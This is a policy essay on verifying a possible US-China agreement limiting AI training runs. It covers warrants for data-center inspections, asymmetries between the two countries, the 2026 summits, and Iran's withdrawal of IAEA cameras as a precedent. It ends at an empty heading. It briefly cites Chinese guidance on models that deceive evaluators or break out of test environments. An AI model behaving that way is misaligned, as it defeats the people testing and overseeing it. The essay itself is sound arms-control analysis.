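The US Additional Protocol with the IAEA excludes IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance, and to locations and information associated with them. The United States alone decides what the exclusion covers. Because the IAEA agreed to this in the text, the United States can refuse access on these grounds without violating the agreement. The comparable power to refuse inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) exists only in US law, and the other members never accepted it.

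An openly stated exclusion is fairer to the other side, which can judge the value of the remaining access before signing. The exclusion did little harm in the nuclear case because nobody was relying on the IAEA to show that the United States had no nuclear weapons. But inspections under an AI agreement would have to show that the United States wasn't conducting forbidden training. If the Pentagon could exclude any data center, China would learn almost nothing from inspecting the others.

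A narrower exclusion might work if unexplained chip time counted as training. A government that kept inspectors out of a military data hall would then have to train less elsewhere, which would give it a reason to exclude only clusters whose secrets were worth the lost training. Inspectors would still need a reliable count of the chips, and the exclusion the United States uses for nuclear inspections would let it withhold that count.

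### A request from Beijing

Suppose that an AI agreement is in force and that Congress has copied the 1998 chemical inspection law. Chinese satellites find a building in Ohio that the United States hasn't declared and that gives off about as much heat as 10,000 AI chips. China requests a challenge inspection, and the agreement requires the United States to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

The inspection request first goes to the State Department, which must authorize the visit. The president could block it on national security grounds. In this scenario, he decides that the building has nothing to do with national security and that refusing would look like an admission of wrongdoing.

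Officials then have to notify the owner, a private company that rents out computing power, and include appropriate evidence from the Chinese request in the notice. The law lets them choose when to give notice of a challenge inspection. They wait until FBI agents are outside, since a company with several hours' warning could delete its logs. The company's lawyer refuses consent without giving a reason, as the law allows.

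Even if Congress made it illegal to carry out a training run above 10²⁵ operations without permission, a federal magistrate judge could refuse a warrant to inspect a data center. An FBI agent could swear to the judge, without the company present, that the building uses a great deal of electricity and appears to contain AI chips. But neither these facts nor the building's heat would show whether the chips were training a model or answering questions. China could have an intercepted message that might settle the matter, but refuse to share it for fear of exposing its source. Without a warrant, the inspection would not go ahead, yet the United States would still have complied with the agreement if it contained the CWC's clause on constitutional obligations.

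The result could have been different if Congress had also made it a crime to operate a large AI cluster without registering it. The agent would then have had to show only that the cluster probably existed. The heat, the electricity bills and a supplier's record of 1,250 eight-chip servers delivered to the address might well have been enough. Officials can detect a building full of chips much more easily than they can find out what the chips have computed, so a registration requirement would help challenge inspections more than any change in the rules for warrants.

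With the warrant, the inspectors enter alongside the FBI. The warrant must list the areas, equipment and records they may examine, so the agent asked for the server halls, the network diagram, the power readings and the job logs. The inspectors count the chips and trace the cables. When they want to re-run part of a job, the company objects that its customer's code is research data. The exception applies because the agreement specifically requires re-runs. Machines brought to the site do the re-run without showing anyone the code.

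The judge might still have refused to allow the search. The agreement could then treat every chip in the building as having been used for training since satellites first detected the heat. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, 10,000 chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, more than twice the limit. The United States would have to account for the building or lose its permission to train, even though the Constitution had prevented it from looking inside.

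That rule would protect China, but it would let one uncooperative company in Ohio stop OpenAI and Anthropic from training. Congress could prevent this by authorizing regulators to cut off power to an unregistered cluster, which they could do without entering the building. The company could challenge the shutoff order in court, and its case would be strongest if the government had acted because the company exercised its right to refuse a search. The order should therefore be based on the company's failure to register its chips.

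## What the United States and China would each give up

An inspection agreement would probably give American and Chinese inspectors the same formal rights. But the two governments would give up different things by admitting each other's inspectors, because they keep different secrets and already know different things about each other.

### What each side can already see

Information about data centers is generally more public in the United States than in China. Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to report what they spend on buildings and equipment. Large sites usually need local planning approval and generator permits, and the applications are public. Residents fight the projects at hearings, and reporters write about them. A Chinese analyst could use satellite images and news reports to work out where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra and roughly how many chips it used.

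Less public information is available about Chinese data centers. Alibaba and Tencent publish accounts for their shareholders, and local governments publish tenders and some planning notices. But in 2023 Chinese data providers cut off foreign access to some corporate and academic databases, and Chinese journalists have much less freedom to investigate a state project. Satellite images fill part of the gap, but *How to Catch a GPU* warns that the evidence that outsiders can detect a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single study, and that researchers have paid too little attention to active concealment.

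For models, China is the more open country. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, often with a paper describing the training. DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) and that the model uses 37 billion of its weights to process each one. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so anyone can estimate the total:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

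American developers usually keep the figures for such an estimate secret, along with the weights of their best models. There are exceptions in both countries, since Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed and OpenAI has released the weights of some smaller ones.

This openness would help inspectors less than it seems to. The estimate relies on DeepSeek's own figures, leaves out failed and experimental runs, and could be made only after training had finished. The openness also may not last. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes open-weight releases as a way for Chinese firms to make up for lower-quality chips while American companies hold a narrow lead. A Chinese company that took the lead might stop publishing.

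| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Location of large sites** | Mostly public | Partly public |
| **Spending** | Detailed company accounts | Accounts of listed companies, less on state projects |
| **Weights of leading models** | Mostly secret | Often published |
| **Training methods** | Mostly secret | Often described after release |
| **Unreleased models** | Secret | Secret |
| **Military computing** | Secret | Secret |

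American inspectors in China would learn most about the hardware, such as where the chips are and how many of them work. Chinese inspectors in the United States would already know much of this about American hardware, and would be most likely to learn something new by checking the training itself.

### What inspections would cost each country

American companies would have to open far more computing power to inspection than Chinese companies would. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the large AI clusters Epoch could identify, and China had about 15%. The sample covered no more than a fifth of the world's total, and Chinese clusters are harder to find, so the true gap may be smaller.

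The United States also has more to lose if an inspector steals a model, because Chinese developers have already published many of theirs, although they may have better ones they haven't released. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the accusation "groundless." Members of Congress who believe the accusation will see Chinese inspectors as another way to steal American secrets.

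China would give up the most by letting inspectors examine its chips. Inspectors would count them and read their serial numbers, which could reveal how smugglers brought restricted American chips into China. American investigators could then use the inspection record to trace the suppliers and sanction the buyers. American companies would run no comparable risk because they bought most of their chips legally. The count would also show how well China's own chip industry is doing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the Chinese are "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he is right, Beijing may not want inspectors to confirm it.

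An agreement could offer an amnesty for smuggled chips. The inspectorate would keep the serial numbers sealed, use them only to check that no chip had moved, and tell Washington only the total. American officials would give up evidence of crimes, which Congress would dislike. But without an amnesty, a Chinese company would have a reason to hide smuggled chips even if it did not intend to break the training limit, and inspectors who found them would reasonably take them for an undeclared cluster.

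It is harder to say which country's armed forces would lose more. The Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, so companies that train AI models can also handle sensitive American work. China has the same problem because its policy is to share technology between civilian companies and the military. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the People's Liberation Army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

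### Three ways to define equal treatment

Suppose that the United States declares 80 large sites and China declares 20. (These numbers are invented, but American sites do outnumber Chinese ones in public lists.) The simplest rule would let each country make 20 visits a year. American inspectors could then visit every Chinese site each year, but Chinese inspectors could visit only a quarter of the American ones, so if one American site broke the rules, they would have a 25% chance of visiting it that year.

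Alternatively, inspectors could cover an equal share of each country's computing power. If the share is half, Chinese inspectors visit 40 American sites and American inspectors visit ten Chinese ones. Each side has the same chance of visiting a site where a violation is taking place. But four million American chips go uninspected, compared with one million in China, so China still has to accept more uncertainty. The United States has to host four times as many visits as China, with four times as many opportunities for a leak.

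Neither rule covers undeclared clusters. For these, the fairest aim might be to give each government the same chance of catching the other. Suppose that satellites, public records and informants would reveal 80% of hidden American clusters but only 50% of hidden Chinese ones. To raise both figures to 90%, challenge inspections would have to find half of the remaining American clusters and four fifths of the remaining Chinese ones. American inspectors would therefore need to search more often or more thoroughly in China than Chinese inspectors would in the United States.

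Equal confidence in both countries' compliance is the best goal for an inspectorate planning its visits, but it would make a poor treaty clause. Beijing would probably call the resulting unequal inspections discrimination. It could also dispute the figures used to justify them, since nobody can measure how many hidden clusters go unnoticed. American intelligence agencies also have excellent satellites, which may offset some of the advantage China gets from reporting in American newspapers.

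A common rule that produces different numbers of visits would be more practical. Each country could receive one routine visit a year for every 100,000 declared chips, which would mean 80 visits in the United States and 20 in China. The Soviet Union accepted this sort of imbalance in the 1987 missile treaty. For challenge inspections, the agreement could start with equal annual quotas and reduce the quota for any state that published records its rival could check, such as grid connections for large sites or sales by its chipmakers. Each country could then choose between more openness and more inspectors.

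Equal limits on training can affect the two countries unequally. A complete halt would leave Chinese companies behind for as long as it lasted. A common ceiling on each training run would let them catch up, because American companies would reach it first and could go no further. So China would probably want to move quickly from a halt to inspected training under a low ceiling, whereas the United States would want a higher one. Negotiators should settle the ceiling before they discuss visits, because the ceiling affects relative gains much more than visits do.

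### China's record with foreign inspectors

China has hosted foreign inspectors for decades. It has belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997, has declared former weapons production facilities, and accepts routine inspections of its chemical industry. OPCW inspectors also monitor the destruction of chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China during the Second World War. China has a clear interest in that work because Japan must pay for it. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that China and the OPCW have also held a joint workshop on AI and chemical safety.

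The IAEA inspects some civilian nuclear plants under China's voluntary offer. *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests that this could be a useful precedent for AI, because the IAEA works with Chinese agencies that are technically competent even though they aren't independent of the Communist Party. The point about competence is fair, but inspections of plants that China volunteered are weak evidence of how it would treat a site it wanted to hide.

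Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. In the negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, China wanted inspections to require approval by a large majority. The draft of June 1996 required a simple majority of the 51-member council. After talks between Washington and Beijing, the negotiators raised this to 30 votes, and China signed. China had also objected to inspections triggered by a country's own satellites and other intelligence, which favored the states with the best equipment, but the final treaty allows such evidence.

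The test-ban treaty has never come into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it, so no one has seen how China would respond to an inspection request. But China's position in the treaty negotiations suggests that it will want a vote before any challenge inspection of a data center. It may object less to satellite evidence now that it has a large satellite fleet of its own.

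The closest Chinese precedent for giving access in return for permission comes from accounting. For more than a decade, Beijing cited sovereignty and state secrets to prevent the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American regulator, from properly inspecting the firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 the US Congress passed a law to ban trading in a company's shares if the board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Beijing signed an agreement in August 2022. The board sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, and announced that December that it had obtained complete access for the first time.

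A credible threat to something valuable produced an agreement in two years, after ten years of argument had failed. Accountants could also bring their papers to Hong Kong, so American inspectors didn't have to work on the mainland, whereas they would have to travel to a data center in Inner Mongolia. The agreement has not ended the suspicion. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, said in February 2026 that new board members would examine whether China was gaming the agreement.

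### What Chinese law allows

Chinese regulators can already examine AI training more closely than American regulators can. Poe Zhao, who analyzes Chinese technology, explained in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that China's rules on generative AI let officials inspect training data and algorithms. The rules apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, so a model that a company trained only for its own use, or for the army, could fall outside them.

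China also has newer guidance on frontier risks, but it has no legal force. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a national standards committee, covers risks from models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. Zhao notes that Chinese rules don't give any independent evaluator a continuing role inside a lab like the one METR has at Anthropic.

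Several laws would make it dangerous for Chinese staff to help foreign inspectors:

- The Data Security Law, in force since 2021, forbids companies to hand data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval.
- The counter-espionage law, as revised in 2023, covers documents and data "related to national security and interests," a phrase that it doesn't define closely.
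- The state-secrets law, as revised in 2024, also requires official bodies to protect "work secrets," which are sensitive but fall short of state secrets.

An engineer at a Chinese data center could reasonably fear prosecution for explaining an odd entry in a job log to an American. The agreement would therefore need a Chinese law that protects anyone who answers inspectors' authorized questions and that approves the export of log fingerprints and verdicts. The United States should insist that this law be in force before any Chinese company resumes training, for the same reason that China should want an American law first.

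An American company can refuse entry until officials obtain a warrant. A Chinese company has little prospect of resisting its own government, but it can't safely admit foreigners without that government's approval. Once China's leaders had decided to allow inspections, they could probably give inspectors access faster than an American president could. They could also withdraw it faster, and Chinese courts would be unlikely to stop them.

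### What the 2026 summits agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and discussed AI each time.

| Summit | Outcome on AI | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A dialogue between the governments | A Chinese announcement |
| Washington, September | Another exchange by November and a channel for reporting incidents | Published texts from both governments |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" to follow | Remarks by Bessent and Trump |

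Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal result of the May summit, while Washington issued no parallel statement. The September texts are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence." Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits." *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from each text, and neither mentions verification or inspection.

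In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later, back from Shenzhen, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should never take major military actions by itself. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be extremely hard, since an inspector at a data center can't tell whether an officer elsewhere will approve a missile launch.

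Trump went further on the same day. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he told reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi, "the two of us," would set up joint guardrails. He gave no details. In China, he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. These statements are easier to reconcile if he objects mainly to international bodies. He might then prefer mutual inspections by the two countries to an agency in The Hague or Vienna. In the Chinese account of the meeting, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control.

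Past agreements between the two countries give reason for caution. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls some of them in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. China suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. When the US defense secretary tried to use a crisis telephone line during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the Chinese military didn't connect the call. In 2015 both governments promised not to steal trade secrets with the intent of helping their companies, but neither trusted the other to judge intent. An AI agreement should therefore define violations by things inspectors can count, such as chips and operations, and make clear that visits continue during unrelated crises.

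Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, shortly before their trade truce expires on 10 January. The latest American steps on oversight are domestic. On 3 December the companies that had signed the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors' reports might reassure the US government about OpenAI, but the Chinese government has no guarantee of seeing them.

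### Chips as a threat and as a payment

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. Exporters now need licenses to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and warned of countermeasures. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. This suggests that the White House saw it as security policy as well as a trade measure.

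The rule may make Chinese training harder to watch. When a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia, Washington has some influence over the equipment through its export licenses, and Malaysia might agree to inspections. If the developer moves the work to China, Washington loses that influence, although the developer may end up with fewer or slower chips.

Restrictions like these are the most obvious way to apply the strategy that Salib and Goldstein (2026) recommend in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that China will never accept an agreement on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The 2022 audit agreement supports their argument, since Beijing gave way when its companies stood to lose their American listings.

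A threat makes refusal worse for China but doesn't make the agreement better. If Beijing believes that accepting means permanent second place, the threat has to be enormous. The United States would do better to combine the threat with a ceiling on the size of training runs that lets Chinese developers catch up in size, even though American companies would hate the ceiling.

The threat to restrict chip sales may also be weaker than it was. The best Nvidia chip that China can buy with a license is still the H200, which was two generations behind Nvidia's newest processors at the start of 2026. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they want to build their own chips. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that China is working on every stage of AI development, from chips upwards. If that effort succeeds, American restrictions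 will matter less each year. Beijing may instead have already decided that American chips are too unreliable to depend on, which would explain the weak orders equally well and would also make the restrictions matter less.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Washington shouldn't bargain with chips. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he recommends "AI safety in parallel," in which each country acts on AI risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Officials and researchers would exchange methods for detecting dangerous abilities and learn how seriously the other side takes them. Sheehan argues, for example, that a country should want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. He considers enforceable binding agreements unlikely for now and would treat one as a bonus.

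Sheehan objects to bargaining, arguing that safety work done as a half-hearted concession will fail and that the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want only looser chip controls. This is convincing for research, because nobody can force an engineer to look hard for flaws in a model. It is less so for inspections, because a grudging host can still let inspectors count chips and trace cables, just as Soviet officers let them count missiles. Chips could even be part of the exchange, with sales limited to declared sites where inspectors had installed monitors before delivery.

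Sheehan's approach would be easier to start than an inspection agreement, and it might prevent some accidents. But he says American officials couldn't simply trust Chinese assurances. Talks can help by showing that the other side understands a danger, but they can't show what its clusters are running, so they wouldn't give either government enough reason to keep its own companies' training paused. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

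### Whether Beijing wants verification

American skeptics think China would welcome a slowdown as a chance to catch up. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues that China is behind in models and hardware, and so gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. The institute also argues that counting and capping weapons is the wrong approach for a general-purpose technology. Its first argument supports inspections, because China could gain in this way only if the United States observed a halt and China evaded it. If inspectors could verify the halt, China would have to stop too, which Salib and Goldstein expect it to resist.

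Chinese leaders say they take the danger seriously. At the World AI Forum in 2026, Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control," according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He also asked for technological monitoring and early warning systems. That could include monitoring data centers, but he didn't mention foreign inspectors, and the passage could equally describe China's monitoring of its own companies. MIRI wants an international halt and compiled the quotations as encouraging signs, so the selection is probably favorable.

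Beijing has reasons to distrust the American proposals too. Kimmel thinks China may see a deal to limit computing as a covert way to contain its rise. China is also reluctant to offer the transparency that arms control requires, and it appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position. American AI companies have encouraged this suspicion. Anthropic has asked policymakers to tighten controls on the computing power available to Chinese labs, and its chief executive wrote in the essay calling for slower development that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. A Chinese official could conclude that Anthropic wants the slowdown to apply mainly to China.

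Some Chinese scholars are interested in technical checks that would expose very little. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University proposes third-party tests and tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. She writes that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. An essay in Lawfare makes the same case to American readers. Existing proof systems are far too slow for frontier training, so Dong is too optimistic if she means to include it. Her examples concern finished models, for which such proofs are closer to practical.

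The most promising sign is that Chinese and Western researchers are working on the problem together. In November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how to turn broad goals into claims that one country can check about the other. It discusses verification by oversight, by proof and through infrastructure, which would presumably include inspectors reading a log, cryptographic proofs and monitors on a cluster's cables, respectively. According to the paper, these methods differ in maturity, and finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and industry.

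Governments could begin that testing before they agree on a halt. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the official dialogue to prepare verification measures. A first trial might use one commercial data center in each country, a small model whose weights are already public, and monitors that both sides had built and taken apart. An American company would not put a valuable model at risk, and a Chinese company could use chips it had bought legally. Each government would still have to decide whether to issue visas to the other's engineers and let them into the building.

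## What happens when a state withdraws access: Iran and the IAEA cameras

A government that has admitted inspectors can threaten to send them away. The threat matters because other governments have come to rely on the inspectors' reports. Iran has made such threats since 2021 and carried out several. Each time, the IAEA reported what its inspectors could no longer see.

### From extra cameras to closed sites

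In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States and China, to limit its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. The deal gave IAEA inspectors more access than Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement required. They could visit the enrichment plants daily on request, and they put cameras in the workshops that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. At Natanz, the main enrichment site, a device on the pipes let them monitor enrichment remotely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022).

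President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. A year later Iran began exceeding the deal's limits, but it left the monitoring in place until 2021. On 15 February that year it announced that it would stop its voluntary measures, according to UN News' *IAEA strikes deal with Iran on monitoring of nuclear programme* (2021). The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, went to Tehran and reached a compromise two days before the measures were due to stop. In a joint statement published by the IAEA, the two sides said that monitoring would continue for up to three months and that Iran would still carry out its safeguards agreement in full.

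Under the compromise, the equipment kept recording, but Iran kept the recordings under seal. Its nuclear chief, Ali-Akbar Salehi, said on television that Iran would delete them and take down the cameras if the sanctions remained after three months, according to IRNA's *Iran to Disable IAEA Cameras If Sanctions Not Lifted in 3 Months* (2021). When the three months ran out, Iran extended the arrangement by a month, then kept the cameras running for another year without handing over the data. In April 2022 its envoy said the IAEA would get none of it until the 2015 deal was fully back in force, according to Press TV's *IAEA will have no access to surveillance camera data until JCPOA revived* (2022).

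On 8 June 2022, the IAEA's board censured Iran for failing to explain nuclear material at three undeclared sites. The same day, Iran asked the agency to remove all the equipment it had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. Over the next three days, inspectors took down 27 cameras, a monitoring device at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy-water plant. *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal* (Gambrell 2022) places the cameras at Natanz, Arak, Isfahan and Tehran. About 40 others stayed because Iran's safeguards agreement required them (World Nuclear News, *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*). IAEA head Rafael Grossi warned that without the removed cameras, the state of Iran's program would be "anybody's guess" (The Iran Primer, *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*).

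Iran promised in March 2023 to allow more monitoring, and in May inspectors put some cameras back in centrifuge-parts workshops in Isfahan. This restored only a small part of the monitoring they had lost.

The next break was much larger. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the following day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes what followed. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. By 19 November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to the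 IAEA (2025). The next day the board asked Grossi for regular reports on Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, which stopped inspections a second time.

Since then inspectors have entered only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. In a report of 13 November the IAEA urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting them back into other sites (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister had already ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني»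 في غياب المفتشين*). At the end of the month Iran's nuclear chief said the IAEA couldn't demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

### Access Iran had volunteered and access it owed

Iran was entitled to withdraw some of this access, much as a nuclear-armed state can withdraw a plant it has voluntarily offered for inspection, but it was still required to provide the rest.

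| Access | Basis | What Iran did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 cameras and two measuring devices | The 2015 deal | Kept the recordings from February 2021, ended the monitoring in June 2022 |
| Wider access to information and places under the Additional Protocol | Signed in 2003, never ratified, applied provisionally | Stopped in February 2021 |
| Early plans of new nuclear facilities | Binding, according to the IAEA | Stopped in February 2021 |
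| Material accounts and inspections at declared facilities | Safeguards agreement, in force since 1974 | Mostly stopped after June 2025 |

Iran stopped sending early plans on the day it ended its voluntary measures, but the IAEA (2021) replied that no state can change the obligation to send them on its own. The agency says the same of the 2025 suspension law, because the safeguards agreement has no clause allowing Iran to suspend it.

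The access Iran was legally required to give inspectors lasted four years longer than most of the access it gave voluntarily, which is a reason to put essential monitoring of data centers in the treaty itself. Iran ended the required access only after a war, but the legal obligation has not brought the inspectors back.

### How a gap in the record becomes permanent

Inspectors maintain continuity of knowledge by starting from a count they trust and recording every later change. Suppose a workshop holds 1,000 centrifuge parts and can make 100 a month (both figures are invented). While the cameras run, inspectors can add the parts they see being made to their original count and compare the total with the state's declaration.

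Then the cameras are off for five months. When the inspectors return, they are told that the workshop made 200 parts in that time, and they count 1,200 in total, as expected. But the workshop could have made 500 and hidden the other 300 in a building the inspectors don't know about. New cameras will record every part the workshop makes from then on, but they can't show whether those 300 exist, so even ten years of perfect monitoring would not reduce the doubt.

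A short gap in monitoring does less harm because a workshop can make only a limited number of centrifuges in that time. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2022) put the tolerable interruption at three to four weeks. In September, after a twelve-week gap, a report with the same title concluded that the IAEA would need all of Iran's records, extra inspections and proof that the sealed recordings were complete. Even then, it would face "considerable challenges" in confirming how many centrifuges Iran had.

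The sealed recordings could have covered the 15 months before the cameras came down, except at a workshop in Karaj. An apparent attack there in June 2021 destroyed one of the four cameras, and its footage was still missing early the next year, according to Sawt Beirut International. Iran removed the other three and didn't agree to replacements until December 2021. The IAEA couldn't rule out that the workshop had been producing parts in the meantime.

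Inspectors kept track of the uranium for much longer because they could still enter the enrichment plants and measure what came out. They lost that access in June 2025. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb. Satellite images later showed vehicles around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but couldn't show whether the uranium was still there.

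### Pressure, or an answer to broken promises

There is good evidence that Iran used access as a bargaining tool. Salehi said on television what he wanted in return and by when, and holding the recordings gave Iran something to trade. Iran also twice withdrew access on the day of a critical vote in Vienna. The 2022 vote concerned undeclared nuclear material, not whether Washington had kept its promise on sanctions.

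Iran says that others broke the deal first. The United States restored sanctions while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran left the cameras running for about four years afterwards, although it withheld the recordings from February 2021. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said in November 2026 that the loss of continuity "has a cause," meaning the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites (Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*). He has a point about how that gap began, because the attacks stopped the inspections before Iran passed its law.

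The bombing explains why the gap in monitoring began better than it explains why the gap has lasted. Grossi has said repeatedly that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out, and Iran is also refusing access to facilities that weren't bombed. But Iran may fear that a list of what survived would help a future attacker. It told the IAEA that monitoring talks can't proceed under American threats against its nuclear facilities, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

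Each account is probably true of some moments, and sometimes both are. Negotiators of an AI agreement have to plan for a host state that withdraws access to win new concessions, and for one that withdraws it because it never received what it was promised.

Iran did gain secrecy. The IAEA doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran has or the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant that Iran has declared at Isfahan. Uncertainty about its uranium enriched to 60% also gives Iran something to bargain with now that it has lost much of its enrichment capacity.

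Iran did not get the sanctions relief it had asked for. The talks on reviving the deal failed, and in September 2025 the Security Council's earlier resolutions came back into force, requiring Iran to suspend all enrichment. A year later the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council. The cameras don't account for all of this, since the finding of June 2025 rested mainly on Iran's failure to explain undeclared nuclear material. But Iran had also given up much of the evidence it would need to show that it wasn't hiding centrifuges. It is impossible to know whether more openness would have prevented the attacks, though the enrichment plants were bombed while inspectors still had regular access to them.

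### A month without monitors at a data center

A gap of three or four weeks, which the IAEA could tolerate in a centrifuge workshop, would be far too long at a large data center. At the chip speed that the MIRI draft treaty assumes, 100,000 AI chips could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. If an agreement forbade training runs above 10²⁵ operations without permission, the chips could complete 26 runs at that limit in those 30 days, the first in about 28 hours.

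When inspectors returned, they could count the chips and check the serial numbers, so they would soon know whether any were missing. That is easier than finding centrifuge parts that nobody has ever counted. Finding out what the chips had done would be much harder. Re-runs would test only the work the company admitted to, and a forbidden model could be stored on a few drives in another city.

If the building had stayed cold for the whole month, satellite data could show that the state hadn't used it for training. If it had been warm, the agreement could count the whole month as training, but any forbidden model the state had trained would still exist.

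### Before and after training resumes

A state that is still waiting for permission has a strong reason to keep its inspectors. Suppose, using invented figures, that permission is worth 100 to the state, with 70 coming from the first model it trains and 30 from later ones, and that training without permission is worth 50. If the state expels the inspectors while it is still waiting, it gives up 100 to gain 50.

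Once the state has trained the first model, it already has the 70, and it keeps the weights whatever happens to the agreement. Expelling the inspectors would now lose it 30 and gain it 50. The inequality that led the state to accept inspectors compared totals at the start, so it doesn't guarantee that the state will still want them a year later.

A state can benefit from threatening to withdraw inspectors' access without carrying out the threat. It could ask for more chips or a higher ceiling on training runs in return for letting the inspectors stay. The best time to ask would be just after a run had finished, since an interruption halfway through would waste the computation already done.

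If sanctions or rivals' training runs cut the value of training without permission from 50 to 25, a state would again lose by expelling the inspectors. New models also become outdated quickly in a race, so a state would normally want permission to train the next one. But an agreement that slows everyone down keeps the first model near the frontier for longer, which makes permission for the next one less urgent.

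Iran's behavior fits part of this argument. It kept the cameras running while it still hoped for sanctions relief, and had them removed when the talks were going badly. But Iran had lost its benefits before it cut the monitoring, whereas a state that has resumed training would still have them. The case therefore shows that a host becomes less careful when it expects little more from the agreement, but not how a host would behave after getting most of what it wanted.

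### Terms that would weaken the threat

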